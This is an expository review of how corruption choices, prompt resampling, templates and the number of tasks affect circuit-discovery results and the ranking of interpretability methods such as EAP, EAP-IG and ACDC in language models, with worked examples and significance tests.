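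Li and Janson measured the importance of all 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacing its activations with zeros, 18% as much as using activations from another random prompt, 33% as much as using average activations, and 89% as much as using activations from a corrupted prompt that changes only the names. If they are right, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation comes from the zeros disrupting the model rather than from removing something it needs.

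The order of the components also depends on what replaces their activations. Li and Janson compared the ranking from name-changing prompts with the rankings from other replacements. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both average activations and random prompts, and 0.59 for zeros, which is low enough that a component could be near the top of one list and far down the other.

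The same corruption rule can be much more severe on one task than on another. One such rule replaces a prompt's activations with those from another prompt in the dataset. Li and Janson's greater-than prompts all share one template, so the two prompts differ only in the event and the years. Their IOI prompts have several templates, so a prompt about finding a bone at a store may receive activations from one about a long argument. Almost every word then differs, and the replacement does much more damage. A benchmark that applies this rule to both tasks therefore does not hold the severity of the corruption constant.

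### Swapping the letters or the answers

Wong and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" They made one kind of corrupted prompt by swapping the letters of two options and another by swapping their contents. They then patched clean activations into the corrupted run at the line break after each option.

The researchers compared two patches. The first replaced the whole activation, and the second changed only its value along a single direction, which they had found by training a linear classifier to recognise the correct option. The table gives the share of the clean answer's logit that each patch restored when they matched options by letter.

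| Model | Corruption | Whole activation | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Letters exchanged | **0.937** | 0.870 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Contents exchanged | 0.178 | **0.747** |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters exchanged | **0.717** | 0.450 |
| Qwen3-8B | Contents exchanged | **0.910** | 0.380 |

In Llama, the whole activation works slightly better when the letters move and much worse when the contents move. In Qwen, it works better with both corruptions. A researcher who tested only Llama could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which corruption they used.

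Wong and colleagues suggest that replacing the whole activation in Llama brings in content that doesn't fit the surrounding prompt, while changing one direction leaves most of the activation alone. This may be part of the explanation, but when only the letters have moved, matching by letter also pairs options with different contents, and replacing the whole activation works well there. The option's position changes in that case, which may matter, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of position from that of content. The table has no intervals, so the small gap in Llama's first row may not be reliable.

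### How a corruption can favour one method

A change in the components doesn't have to change the order of the methods. If every method tracks the new target equally well, they keep their places. The order can change when a method's errors depend on the corruption, and a small made-up model shows how this happens. Let the score be

m = min(a, 1) + 0.4b,

with clean values a = 1.5 and b = 1. The score stops rising once a reaches 1. Both corruptions below change b to 0, which lowers the score by 0.4, and they differ only in what they do to a.

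| Corrupted value of a | True effect of a | EAP's estimate for a | EAP-IG's estimate for a | Effect of b, true and estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

(The table gives the sizes of the effects and leaves out their signs.)

When a falls to 1.2, the score doesn't change because a is still above 1. EAP uses the slope at the clean value, and EAP-IG averages the slope along the path from 1.2 to 1.5. Both methods get zero for a and correctly rank b above it.

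When *a* falls to 0, the score drops by 1, so *a* now matters more than *b*. The slope at the clean value is still zero, so EAP still assigns no importance to *a* and ranks *b* first. EAP-IG's path runs from 0 to 1.5, with a slope of 1 for the first two-thirds and 0 for the rest, so its estimate is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, which matches the actual drop. With five steps, the estimate is 0.9, and *a* still ranks first. The methods tie under the mild corruption and EAP-IG does better under the strong one, although the model and the clean prompt are the same.

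Other corruptions favour EAP. Take a second score, m = pq + 0.7r, where p, q and r are all 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching p or q alone lowers the score by 1, and patching r alone lowers it by 0.7. EAP estimates all three effects correctly, because the slopes for p and q are both 1 at the clean values. A version of EAP-IG that moves all the values together averages these slopes as p and q fall to 0, which gives 0.5 for each, or 0.6 with five steps. It therefore wrongly ranks r first. If the corruption leaves q at 1, the slope for p stays at 1 and the methods agree again.

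*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the same weakness in real models. It explains that when all activations move together, the score for each edge mixes the edge's own effect with its interactions. In a model that contained both of these calculations, EAP-IG could therefore rank above EAP under a corruption that mainly disturbs a, and below it under one that mainly disturbs p and q. These examples show that a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens in language models.

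### Direct tests of the order of methods

Researchers can test directly whether the corrupted prompt affects the ranking by running several methods under at least two corruptions and comparing the rankings. They can use corrupted prompts when searching for a circuit and when scoring it, and existing tests don't all change the corruption at the same step.

Two of the comparisons in earlier sections are direct tests, and the ranking of methods changed in both. Seth and colleagues changed only the scoring, and CD-T ranked first only with zeros, though they used one task and one seed. Conmy and colleagues changed only the search, and using zeros changed the winner in three of their eight edge comparisons, including one of the two tracr tasks. All three changes of winner involve HISP, whose figures are doubtful.

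Li and Janson found that the same method did best with four kinds of replacement: average activations, random prompts, name- or year-changing prompts, and optimal ablation. They compared ACDC, EAP and two methods that learn a mask over edges, including their own, UGS. On both IOI and greater-than, UGS found the circuits closest to the full model at any given size with all four replacements. With name-changing prompts on IOI, for example, one UGS circuit had 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit that was about as close to the model.

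This is good evidence that a method with a large lead can keep it when the corruption changes. However, it covers two tasks in one model, and the order of the methods below first place may still change. The test with optimal ablation also favours the learned masks, which could be trained for it directly. ACDC and EAP can't practically search with optimal ablation, because the best constants depend on which circuit they are evaluating. Li and Janson therefore took the circuits these two methods had found with name- or year-changing prompts and scored them with optimal ablation.

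The choice of replacement can change the size of a lead without changing the order. Automated circuits were closer to the full model than hand-found ones under all four replacements, but their lead was smallest with optimal ablation. With that replacement, the best automated circuits of the same size as the hand-found ones were 29% closer on IOI and 42% closer on greater-than. With the other three, the automated circuits were 84% to 85% closer on IOI and 70% to 84% closer on greater-than, even with fewer edges.

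Zhang and Wang tested a correction to attribution patching, the node-level version of EAP. If g is the slope at the starting activation, δ the change in activation and H the matrix of second derivatives, their estimate is

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The first term is ordinary attribution patching, and the second corrects for curvature. Estimates with and without the second term were compared with exact patching in 12 combinations of model, task and corruption. The corruptions used random words, other prompts or zeros. Including the second term lowered the median error in all 12 combinations, with reductions ranging from 12% to 90%.

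Zhang and Wang recalculated the exact effects for each corruption, so a method couldn't score lower for correctly reflecting how those effects changed. That can happen when the reference is a fixed circuit found by hand.

The usual name swap may be an exception. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it gave the one-step correction an error of 47%, compared with 22% for plain attribution patching, although the correction had helped in the same model and task with zeros and with other prompts. This looks like a reversal partly because the experiments use different measures. The name-swap figures cover only the five components with the largest effects, while the others are medians over all components. Zhang and Wang argue that the name swap changes the activations too much for one correction to work. Splitting the correction into five steps reduced the error to 18%. Scoring all three corruptions with both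 measures would show whether the name swap changes the order of the methods.

There is strong evidence from several teams, tasks and models that changing the corrupted prompt changes which components a method finds. There is some evidence, mostly from small comparisons, that it also changes how methods rank, though in two comparisons with a clear leader, that method usually stayed first. It is reasonable to expect rankings to change more easily when methods score close together, but these tests differ too much from each other to establish that.

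Researchers could run a better test with MIB's data, which includes eight corruptions of the IOI prompts. They could run EAP and both versions of EAP-IG with each corruption, then score every circuit under all eight. If the methods' ranking changed only when the corruption used for scoring changed, the circuits would not be the cause of the change.

### Fixed or varied corruptions

Using fixed corrupted prompts, as MIB does, keeps different teams' results comparable. If each team chose its own, a team could score higher because its corruption was easier, and teams would have a reason to look for prompts that suited their method. Li and Janson point out that designing these prompts takes judgement and differs from task to task, so leaving the design to each team would add a lot of variation.

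Averaging over many corruptions also has a drawback, since it hides how results differ between them. The name movers stand out when the names change but mostly don't when only the second mention changes. Their average importance over the two experiments describes neither result well. A method could also have the best average without being the best under any of the corruptions.

A ranking based on a fixed corruption can't show whether a method handles large changes in activation, or changes to several names at once, unless the chosen prompts include them. Researchers can also tune their methods to that corruption.

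Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the corruption to see which parts of a circuit persist, which they suggest can separate core mechanisms from artefacts. But a component that appears under only one corruption may do so because it handles the information that this corruption changes, like the head that records the position of the answer. Swapping names or positions is more informative than changing the amplitude of noise, because the researcher knows what information each swap alters.

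Li and Janson would use optimal ablation instead of corrupted prompts. Many tasks have no natural pair of prompts whose words line up. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of", for instance, shifts every later word by one place. Optimal ablation works on any task, and its replacement is constant, so it can't reveal information about the prompt. But it removes all the information a component carries, so it can't isolate one piece, such as the position of a name. With optimal ablation, ACDC and EAP would also have no practical way to search under the conditions of the test.

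A benchmark could fix a small set of corruptions in advance and publish a separate ranking of methods for each, which would vary the corruption while keeping the results comparable. For IOI, one corruption might change the repeated name, another the positions of the names, and a third all the names. Running EAP on each would take little extra compute, though the benchmark would also have to score the extra circuits. Exact patching is already too slow for most of MIB's cells, so most of the new results for exact patching would probably be missing.

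## Experiments that resample or rephrase the prompts

Even when a benchmark fixes its corrupted prompts, a different sample of clean prompts can change the circuit that a method finds. Several studies from 2026 measured how much it changes. Most of them compare circuits with one another instead of comparing methods, so they provide limited evidence about rankings.

### New samples of the same task

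Méloux and colleagues first checked how much an edge's effect varies between prompts. On the IOI and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 Small, they patched every edge on each prompt to measure its effect exactly. The coefficient of variation of an edge's effect was often about 0.5, but it was often above 1 when EAP estimated the effect, so the approximation adds noise.

Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. For an edge with a coefficient of variation of CV, the average over n prompts has a relative standard error of

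CV ÷ √n,

which for a CV of 1 is 10% with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. An edge with a score far above the cut-off will therefore stay in the circuit. The trouble comes near the cut-off, where many edges have similar scores. If two of them differ by 5%, a sample of 100 prompts can't reliably put them in the right order.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much whole circuits change when the prompts change. They ran EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others left out. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases.

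The table breaks these averages down. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer differs from the full model's. There are no figures for greater-than in GPT-2 Small.

| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
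| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |

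The paraphrase average leaves out subject-verb agreement because Méloux and colleagues thought its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Across the five cells that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. EAP-IG's circuit in the last row has only one edge, which makes its perfect score less impressive.

Surprisingly, bootstrap samples change the circuit more than new datasets do. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But a new dataset contains sampling noise too, so two fresh samples should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. The two conditions probably differ in more than how the prompts were resampled, because on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B the bootstrap circuits have an error of 0.66 and those from new datasets have an error of 0.15.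 The bootstrap figures are good evidence that circuits can be unstable, but the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is hard to interpret.

Circuit size also affects the Jaccard index. If two circuits of the same size differ in one edge, their index is 0.75 when each has 7 edges and 0.90 when each has 20. In a related test on IOI, EAP-IG-inputs returned 7 edges in both Llama models and 20 in GPT-2 Small. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, but some of that difference may come from the smaller circuits.

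### Variants of one method

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the method's settings. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared the circuits found by seven variants of EAP with a "median" circuit for each task, which always matches at least one of the seven. On greater-than, the circuit from a version of EAP-IG-inputs that takes the median score over prompts instead of the sum had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit. On IOI, the circuit from a version that measures the slope only on the clean and corrupted prompts, and not at steps between them, had an index of 0.071.

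The first figure comes from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share 3, and the second from circuits of 9 and 6 edges that share 1. The first pair couldn't have scored above 0.36, because one circuit is so much larger than the other. The circuits in that pair also differ in two settings, since the larger one uses average activations as the replacement.

These nearly disjoint circuits have nearly the same circuit error, 0.20 and 0.19 on greater-than and 0.69 for both on IOI. All five variants that use corrupted prompts have an error of 0.69 on IOI, although their circuits range from 3 to 12 edges, and 0.20 on greater-than, where they range from 10 to 23. Perhaps circuits this small hardly affect the output, and the error mostly reflects the corrupted activations everywhere else. If so, the similar errors are not evidence that very different circuits work equally well. Scoring an empty circuit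 would show whether these small circuits affect the error.

Varying several settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small produced 330 circuits, which together used 464 of the model's edges. Only 94 of these edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the published list of frequencies shows four above 80%. No method consistently produced more similar circuits than the others.

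Switching methods can change the circuit more than switching tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG and RelP on 1,000 prompts from each of six tasks in five models. On the same prompt, the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

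The 0.56 partly reflects EAP-IG's tendency to select MLPs, which make up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. Gemma-2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLPs, and each prompt's circuit keeps the top 10%, or about 23. If nearly all of these are MLPs, the circuits can't differ much between tasks.

Li and Subramani also measured two properties of the circuits, reuse and the specificity gap, and the ranking of the methods depends on the units. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit made up of parts that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy on a task drops when the researchers remove that task's circuit than when they remove another task's.

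| Units | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | **88.6%** | 78.4% | 0.7 points | **5.4 points** |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | **4.5%** | **29.4 points** | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG finds more consistent circuits than the other method when the units are whole components, but less consistent ones when the units are neurons. The ranking on specificity also reverses. The differences between methods for neurons are small and might disappear with a new sample of prompts. The difference between components and neurons is much larger than any difference between the methods.

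### Two attempts to make circuits more stable

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that some of EAP-IG's instability comes from how it averages slopes. EAP-IG gives every slope along its path the same weight, as if the activation moved at a constant rate. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based EAP), weights each slope by how far the activation moves during that step:

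CEAP score = Σ ∂m/∂a (at step k) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ), with the sum over k = 0, …, K − 1

A simplified version of their counterexample shows how CEAP and EAP-IG differ. Suppose the path has three steps, and an activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3. The score's slope with respect to the activation is 1, 0 and 1 at those steps. CEAP multiplies each change by its slope and adds the results, giving 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is the activation's true effect. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope, 2/3, by the total change, 5/3, and gets 10/9. If a second activation has a true effect of 1 and both methods estimate it correctly, EAP-IG ranks the two activations in the wrong order.

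Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP always orders such effects correctly when the score is a sum of separate branches. They then compared the methods on the same three tasks in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They took four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit from each, and averaged the Jaccard index over the six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template, the fixed sentence pattern that a dataset fills with different words. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

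CEAP does not consistently lead on faithfulness, though. In GPT-2 XL, it needed fewer edges to match the full model on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results on IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods score edges along a path where all the activations change, whereas the faithfulness test holds everything outside the circuit at its corrupted value. The resulting errors could easily hide CEAP's advantage. Ranking by stability would put CEAP first more reliably than ranking by faithfulness.

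A second approach, *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), works with any discovery method. It runs the method on many random subsets of the prompts and keeps a component only if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits. It leaves a component undecided if neither its presence nor its absence is consistent enough. On the IOI and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 Small, this removed up to 80% of the edges from EAP-IG's circuits with no loss of accuracy.

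The procedure also comes with a guarantee. If each run drops every prompt with probability p, the decisions about the remaining components stay the same, with a chosen level of confidence, after any

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements of prompts. This covers only small changes to the dataset. With p = 0.9, r can't exceed 6 however high τ is. To cover the replacement of 1,000 prompts, p would have to be above 0.9993, which would leave an average of less than one prompt per run. The guarantee may be useful when someone edits a dataset, but it can't promise the same circuit from a completely new sample. It also applies to the circuit and not to how one method ranks against another.

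### Templates as a hidden choice of tasks

Wu and colleagues kept templates separate because they found that different templates can produce almost entirely different circuits. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small, using 30 templates. The circuits fell into two groups, and circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group. Circuits also differed between templates on IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

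The corrupted prompts may explain some of this. In templates such as "The teachers the parent", the last word changes, so the information is already at the position where the model must predict the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the words that change come earlier, and attention heads have to move the information forward. Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts, so it would find different edges for these templates even if the model handled agreement in a similar way. This could account for the two groups, but Wu and colleagues didn't vary the template and the position of the change separately.

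Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit. Averaged scores can be stable even if the prompts behind them use different circuits, so the average Jaccard index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues got for paraphrases doesn't necessarily conflict with Wu and colleagues' results. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, where Wu and colleagues found two clearly separate groups.

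The mix of templates in a benchmark affects both the search for circuits and their scores. Suppose one edge has an effect of 1 on a template that supplies 10% of the prompts and no effect on the other prompts. Its average effect is 0.1, so it ranks below an edge with an effect of 0.2 on every prompt during the search. A small circuit may therefore leave out the edge that matters most for the rarer template.

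The mix of templates determines how much each group counts toward a method's score. In this made-up example, two methods retain different shares of the model's performance on two groups of templates, and the model's own effect is the same size in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Half from each | 80% from group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 50% | 70% | **82%** |
| Method B | 70% | 80% | **75%** | 72% |

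Method A wins whenever more than 60% of the prompts come from group 1. Two benchmarks with different mixes could therefore have different winners, yet both would be called "subject-verb agreement", and neither benchmark's results would show that the winner depends on the mix. If the model uses different circuits for the two groups, choosing the mix is much like choosing how to weight two tasks.

Conmy and colleagues used one IOI template, while Wu and colleagues used 14, made up of seven sentence patterns, each with the names in either order. A method that ranks first on one of these versions of IOI might not rank first on the other, even with the same model, score and rule for corrupting prompts.

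Wu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, because a task can be phrased in countless ways. This doesn't quite follow, since new templates might fall into a few existing groups, as the 30 agreement templates did. They also suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit, but this would make tasks depend on the method used to find circuits. EAP-IG and RelP often identify different circuits for the same prompt, so they could also group prompts into different tasks.

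Training a model to be sparse doesn't appear to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tested models in which most of the weights are zero, which earlier work had linked to smaller circuits. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the extra overlap may only mean that each part of the model is used for more tasks.

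### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits can share few edges and still perform the same computation by different routes. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then other words, then "A B C", and has to answer "D". They kept the layout the same and changed only how common the words were in the training data. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples for each of four frequency bands and for a mixed control, and found 75 circuits in total.

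Even within one band, the average Jaccard index between samples fell from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. Comparing samples from different bands lowered the index by only another 0.013 to 0.032. Instability therefore extends beyond EAP and its variants, and beyond tiny circuits, since these circuits had between 400 and 3,600 edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in every band's circuit and added the edges found in only one band. The average gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the added edges' own band, depending on the model, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly with words from their own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

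Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models on a task that did require two separate mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that the tests miss specialisation. However, the circuits for common and rarer words weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. They attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

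Wu and colleagues report a case in which the circuits clearly weren't equivalent. For "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 Small gave the right verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong form. With the prompt's own circuit, the difference was 0.072. With the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and", it was −0.224, so the wrong form was more likely.

These findings are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the layout, while Wu and colleagues changed the sentence structure. Perhaps new words usually leave the mechanism unchanged, but new templates sometimes change it. Wu and colleagues' finding comes from only one pair of prompts, though, and running the same transfer test on every pair of templates would show how common such failures are.

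The copying experiments also produced an unusual ranking. In the models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of edges recovered 2% to 15%. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG, which scores edges one at a time, can select edges that don't connect into a working circuit. The circuit sizes came from ACDC, which may have helped it. Still, testing only on this task would put ACDC far ahead, whereas Seth and colleagues ranked it last on IOI.

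How a circuit is scored could also affect such a comparison. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. This raised the accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. This practice would help a method that picks a few edges from many components more than one that picks many edges from a few components.

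### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can score very badly on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues argue that this is largely harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as |1 − f|, where f is faithfulness. When the model barely prefers the right answer, the denominator of f is close to zero, so a small error produces a very high unfaithfulness score. On one agreement template, most prompts had low unfaithfulness but one reached 20, even though each prompt had its own circuit.

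They found that the worst scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's effect was small. The raw difference between the circuit and the model tended to grow with the model's effect, so the extreme scores don't mean that the circuit's output is very different from the model's.

A circuit's unfaithfulness score can depend heavily on how a benchmark averages over prompts. To calculate the score, divide the circuit's effect by the full model's and take the ratio's distance from 1. Suppose the full model's effects on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.8 and 0.5. The unfaithfulness scores are 0.05 and 4, with an average of about 2. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 4.3 ÷ 4.1, or an unfaithfulness of about 0.05. Wu and colleagues prefer to combine the effects first, and Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also averages before dividing.

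The two calculations could rank methods differently, because the first gives very large weight to a few prompts on which the model has almost no preference. In the second, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, as they do in the example, where the circuit falls short on one prompt and overshoots on the other. A method with many errors in both directions could therefore score well.

### Unstable circuits and unstable ranks

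These experiments don't directly show that rankings are unstable. A ranking compares scores, and a method can return different edges for each sample but score about the same each time. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39, but their circuit error was 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

What matters for the order of methods A and B is the difference between their scores on the same sample, d = s(A) − s(B). Its variance is

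Var(d) = Var(s(A)) + Var(s(B)) − 2 Cov(s(A), s(B)).

Suppose the two methods' scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true gap between them is 0.2, a new sample almost never reverses their order. If the gap is 0.02, the order reverses about 39% of the time. Samples that are hard for one method are often hard for the other, which makes the difference between the scores more stable. With a correlation of 0.9 between the scores and a gap of 0.02, the order reverses about 19% of the time. These estimates don't take into account the overlap between the circuits.

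Ranks can also change when the circuits stay the same. Mueller and colleagues score the same circuits on public and private test sets, which contain different prompts. On multiple choice in Qwen, EAP and EAP-IG-inputs swap ranks between the two sets, and requiring stable circuits wouldn't have prevented this.

Circuit stability still matters for explaining what a circuit's parts do. It can also matter for rankings if the score, like AUC but unlike faithfulness, penalises a circuit for using different edges that work equally well.

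To measure rank stability directly, a study would have to run at least two methods on the same series of resampled prompts, record each method's score on every sample at matched circuit sizes, and report how often each pair of methods changes order. It would need to resample the prompts used to find circuits separately from those used to score them, because either set can cause a reversal. Recording each prompt's template would also show whether a reversal came from sampling noise or from a different mix of templates.

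Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap experiment has enough samples to count how often one method beats another, but it tests only one method, and their comparison of variants uses fixed data. Wu and colleagues come closer because they ran CEAP and EAP-IG on the same subsamples and measured both overlap and unfaithfulness. However, they report averages and curves, not how often one method beat the other. With only four subsamples, that count would be a rough estimate anyway, but their experiment could be extended to 100 subsamples without a new method or dataset.

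## How many tasks and runs a ranking claim needs

Resampling the prompts 100 times would show how often two methods swap ranks on one task, but not which method would do better on another task. How much evidence a ranking needs therefore depends on what the researchers want to claim.

"Method A beats method B" can be a claim about the tasks in a benchmark, about similar tasks, or about circuit discovery in general. If it covers only the benchmark's own tasks, the uncertainty comes from the prompts and random seeds, and enough runs will resolve it. If it covers similar tasks, researchers also need to know how much A's lead varies from task to task, which they can learn only by testing more tasks. A general claim covers tasks and models unlike any in the benchmark, so it also needs an explanation of why A does better. For example, EAP-IG can detect an activation whose slope is zero on the clean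 prompt, which EAP misses, but it can underrate activations that multiply each other. Researchers can use these differences to predict which tasks should favour each method, then look for tasks where the prediction fails.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* that "method A beats method B" can mean that A does better on average or that it does better on every task, and that the two readings need different statistical tests.

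### Counting wins

The simplest test of a claim about similar tasks is the sign test, which counts the tasks that each method wins. If A and B are equally good, each task is like a coin flip, and the chance that one of them wins all n tasks is

p = 2 × (½)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

The factor of 2 is there because either method could be the one that wins them all.

| Number of tasks | p if one method wins them all |
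|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |

In a two-sided sign test, a claim that one method beats another needs at least six tasks to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With three tasks, one of two equally good methods would win all three a quarter of the time, so p can't fall below 0.25. More runs or larger leads don't lower that limit, because p depends only on the number of tasks and wins.

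Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which, unlike the sign test, ranks the leads by size. It usually detects a difference with fewer tasks, but its lowest possible p is the same as the sign test's, 2¹⁻ⁿ. A paired t-test can give a lower p with four tasks, but it assumes that the leads are normally distributed, and four leads are too few to check this. In Demšar's table for the sign test, which is labelled two-tailed, five wins out of five are significant at 0.05. The exact two-tailed p is 0.0625, so the table seems to give one-tailed thresholds.

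Six tasks are the minimum, and detecting most real differences takes more. If A would win on 80% of similar tasks, it would win all six only 26% of the time. Researchers would need 20 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage with the sign test, and A would have to win at least 15 of them. If A would win on 90% of similar tasks, 12 tasks would be enough.

### Why eleven cells are not eleven tasks

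The sign test requires independent tasks, but MIB's eleven cells overlap. Four of them use IOI, so if the IOI prompts happen to suit a method, it gains an advantage in all four. Five use Llama, so anything unusual about Llama affects all five. A method that won in all eleven cells therefore can't be assigned the p of about 0.001 that it would have if the cells were independent.

A simple model shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose A's lead in a cell is the sum of an overall lead, an effect of the task, an effect of the model and some variation specific to the cell. Treating the two halves of ARC as one task, IOI has four cells, multiple choice and ARC have three each, and arithmetic has one. If task effects have a variance of σ²_task, they add this much to the variance of a plain average over the cells:

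σ²_task × (4² + 3² + 3² + 1²) ÷ 11² = 0.29 σ²_task.

MIB's average over eleven cells has the same variance as an equally weighted average of about 3.5 tasks. The four models have five, three, two and one cells, which by the same calculation is equivalent to 3.1 models. Running IOI on a fifth model would add a twelfth cell but lower the equivalent number of tasks to 3.3, because IOI would make up more of the average. For a claim about similar tasks, it is therefore safer to count MIB as four tasks than as eleven cells, and a method that wins all four tasks has a p-value of 0.125.

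### Comparing more than two methods

Eight methods form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing each pair at 0.05 would produce an average of about 1.4 false differences. Demšar therefore recommends starting with the Friedman test, which covers all the methods at once. It ranks k methods on each of N tasks, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks. Writing Rⱼ for the average rank of method j, the test statistic is

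χ² = 12N ÷ (k(k + 1)) × [Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)² ÷ 4].

The test statistic is zero when all the average ranks are equal and grows as they move apart. Because the test uses only ranks, scores on different tasks don't have to share a scale, but a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.3.

The Friedman test can give a significant result with only four tasks. If three methods are equally good, the chance that they finish in the same order on all four is (1/6)³, or about 0.005. But a significant result shows only that the methods aren't all equal. To find out which ones differ, researchers can follow it with the Nemenyi test, which requires two average ranks to differ by at least the critical difference

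CD = q × √(k(k + 1) ÷ (6N)).

q depends on the number of methods and is 2.343 for three methods at the 0.05 level. On four tasks, the critical difference is 2.343 × √(12 ÷ 24) = 1.66. The largest possible gap in average rank is 2, which occurs when one method is always first and another always last. If the three methods finish in the same order on all four tasks, the test can distinguish the first from the third but not from the second.

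The table gives the critical difference for other numbers of methods and tasks, using Demšar's values of q.

| Methods | Largest possible gap | 4 tasks | 8 tasks | 16 tasks | 32 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.66 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.05 | 2.16 | 1.52 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.25 | 3.71 | 2.62 | 1.86 |

The formula is an approximation that works best with many tasks. For two methods, it counts four wins out of four as significant, although the exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. For three methods on four tasks, it happens to work well, since counting every possible set of ranks gives a probability of 0.042 for a gap above 1.66.

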